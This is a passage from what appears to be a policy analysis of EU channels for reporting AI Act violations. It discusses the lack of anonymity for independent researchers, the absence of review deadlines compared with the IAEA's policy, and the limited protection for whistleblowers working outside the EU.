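Many of the unclear results would be easy to fix. The Commission says it has written procedures to protect people's identities, and it could publish the parts that would not help anyone defeat them. A time limit for the first review would also help people decide when to take their concerns elsewhere. The IAEA's policy is better on this point because it allows personnel to report outside the agency in some circumstances if they have heard nothing in writing for six months.

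People with no professional connection to an AI provider have to use the office's other channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which gives them a reference number but requires their name and contact details. An independent researcher who finds a violation therefore cannot report it anonymously through either tool, even though a large AI company could make that researcher's career difficult too.

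The tool is most limited for people who work outside the EU. An engineer in California or Beijing whose employer sells AI models in Europe may be able to send the office a report, but a European directive cannot stop a dismissal under American or Chinese law. The office might use the evidence to fine the company but be unable to help the person who supplied it.
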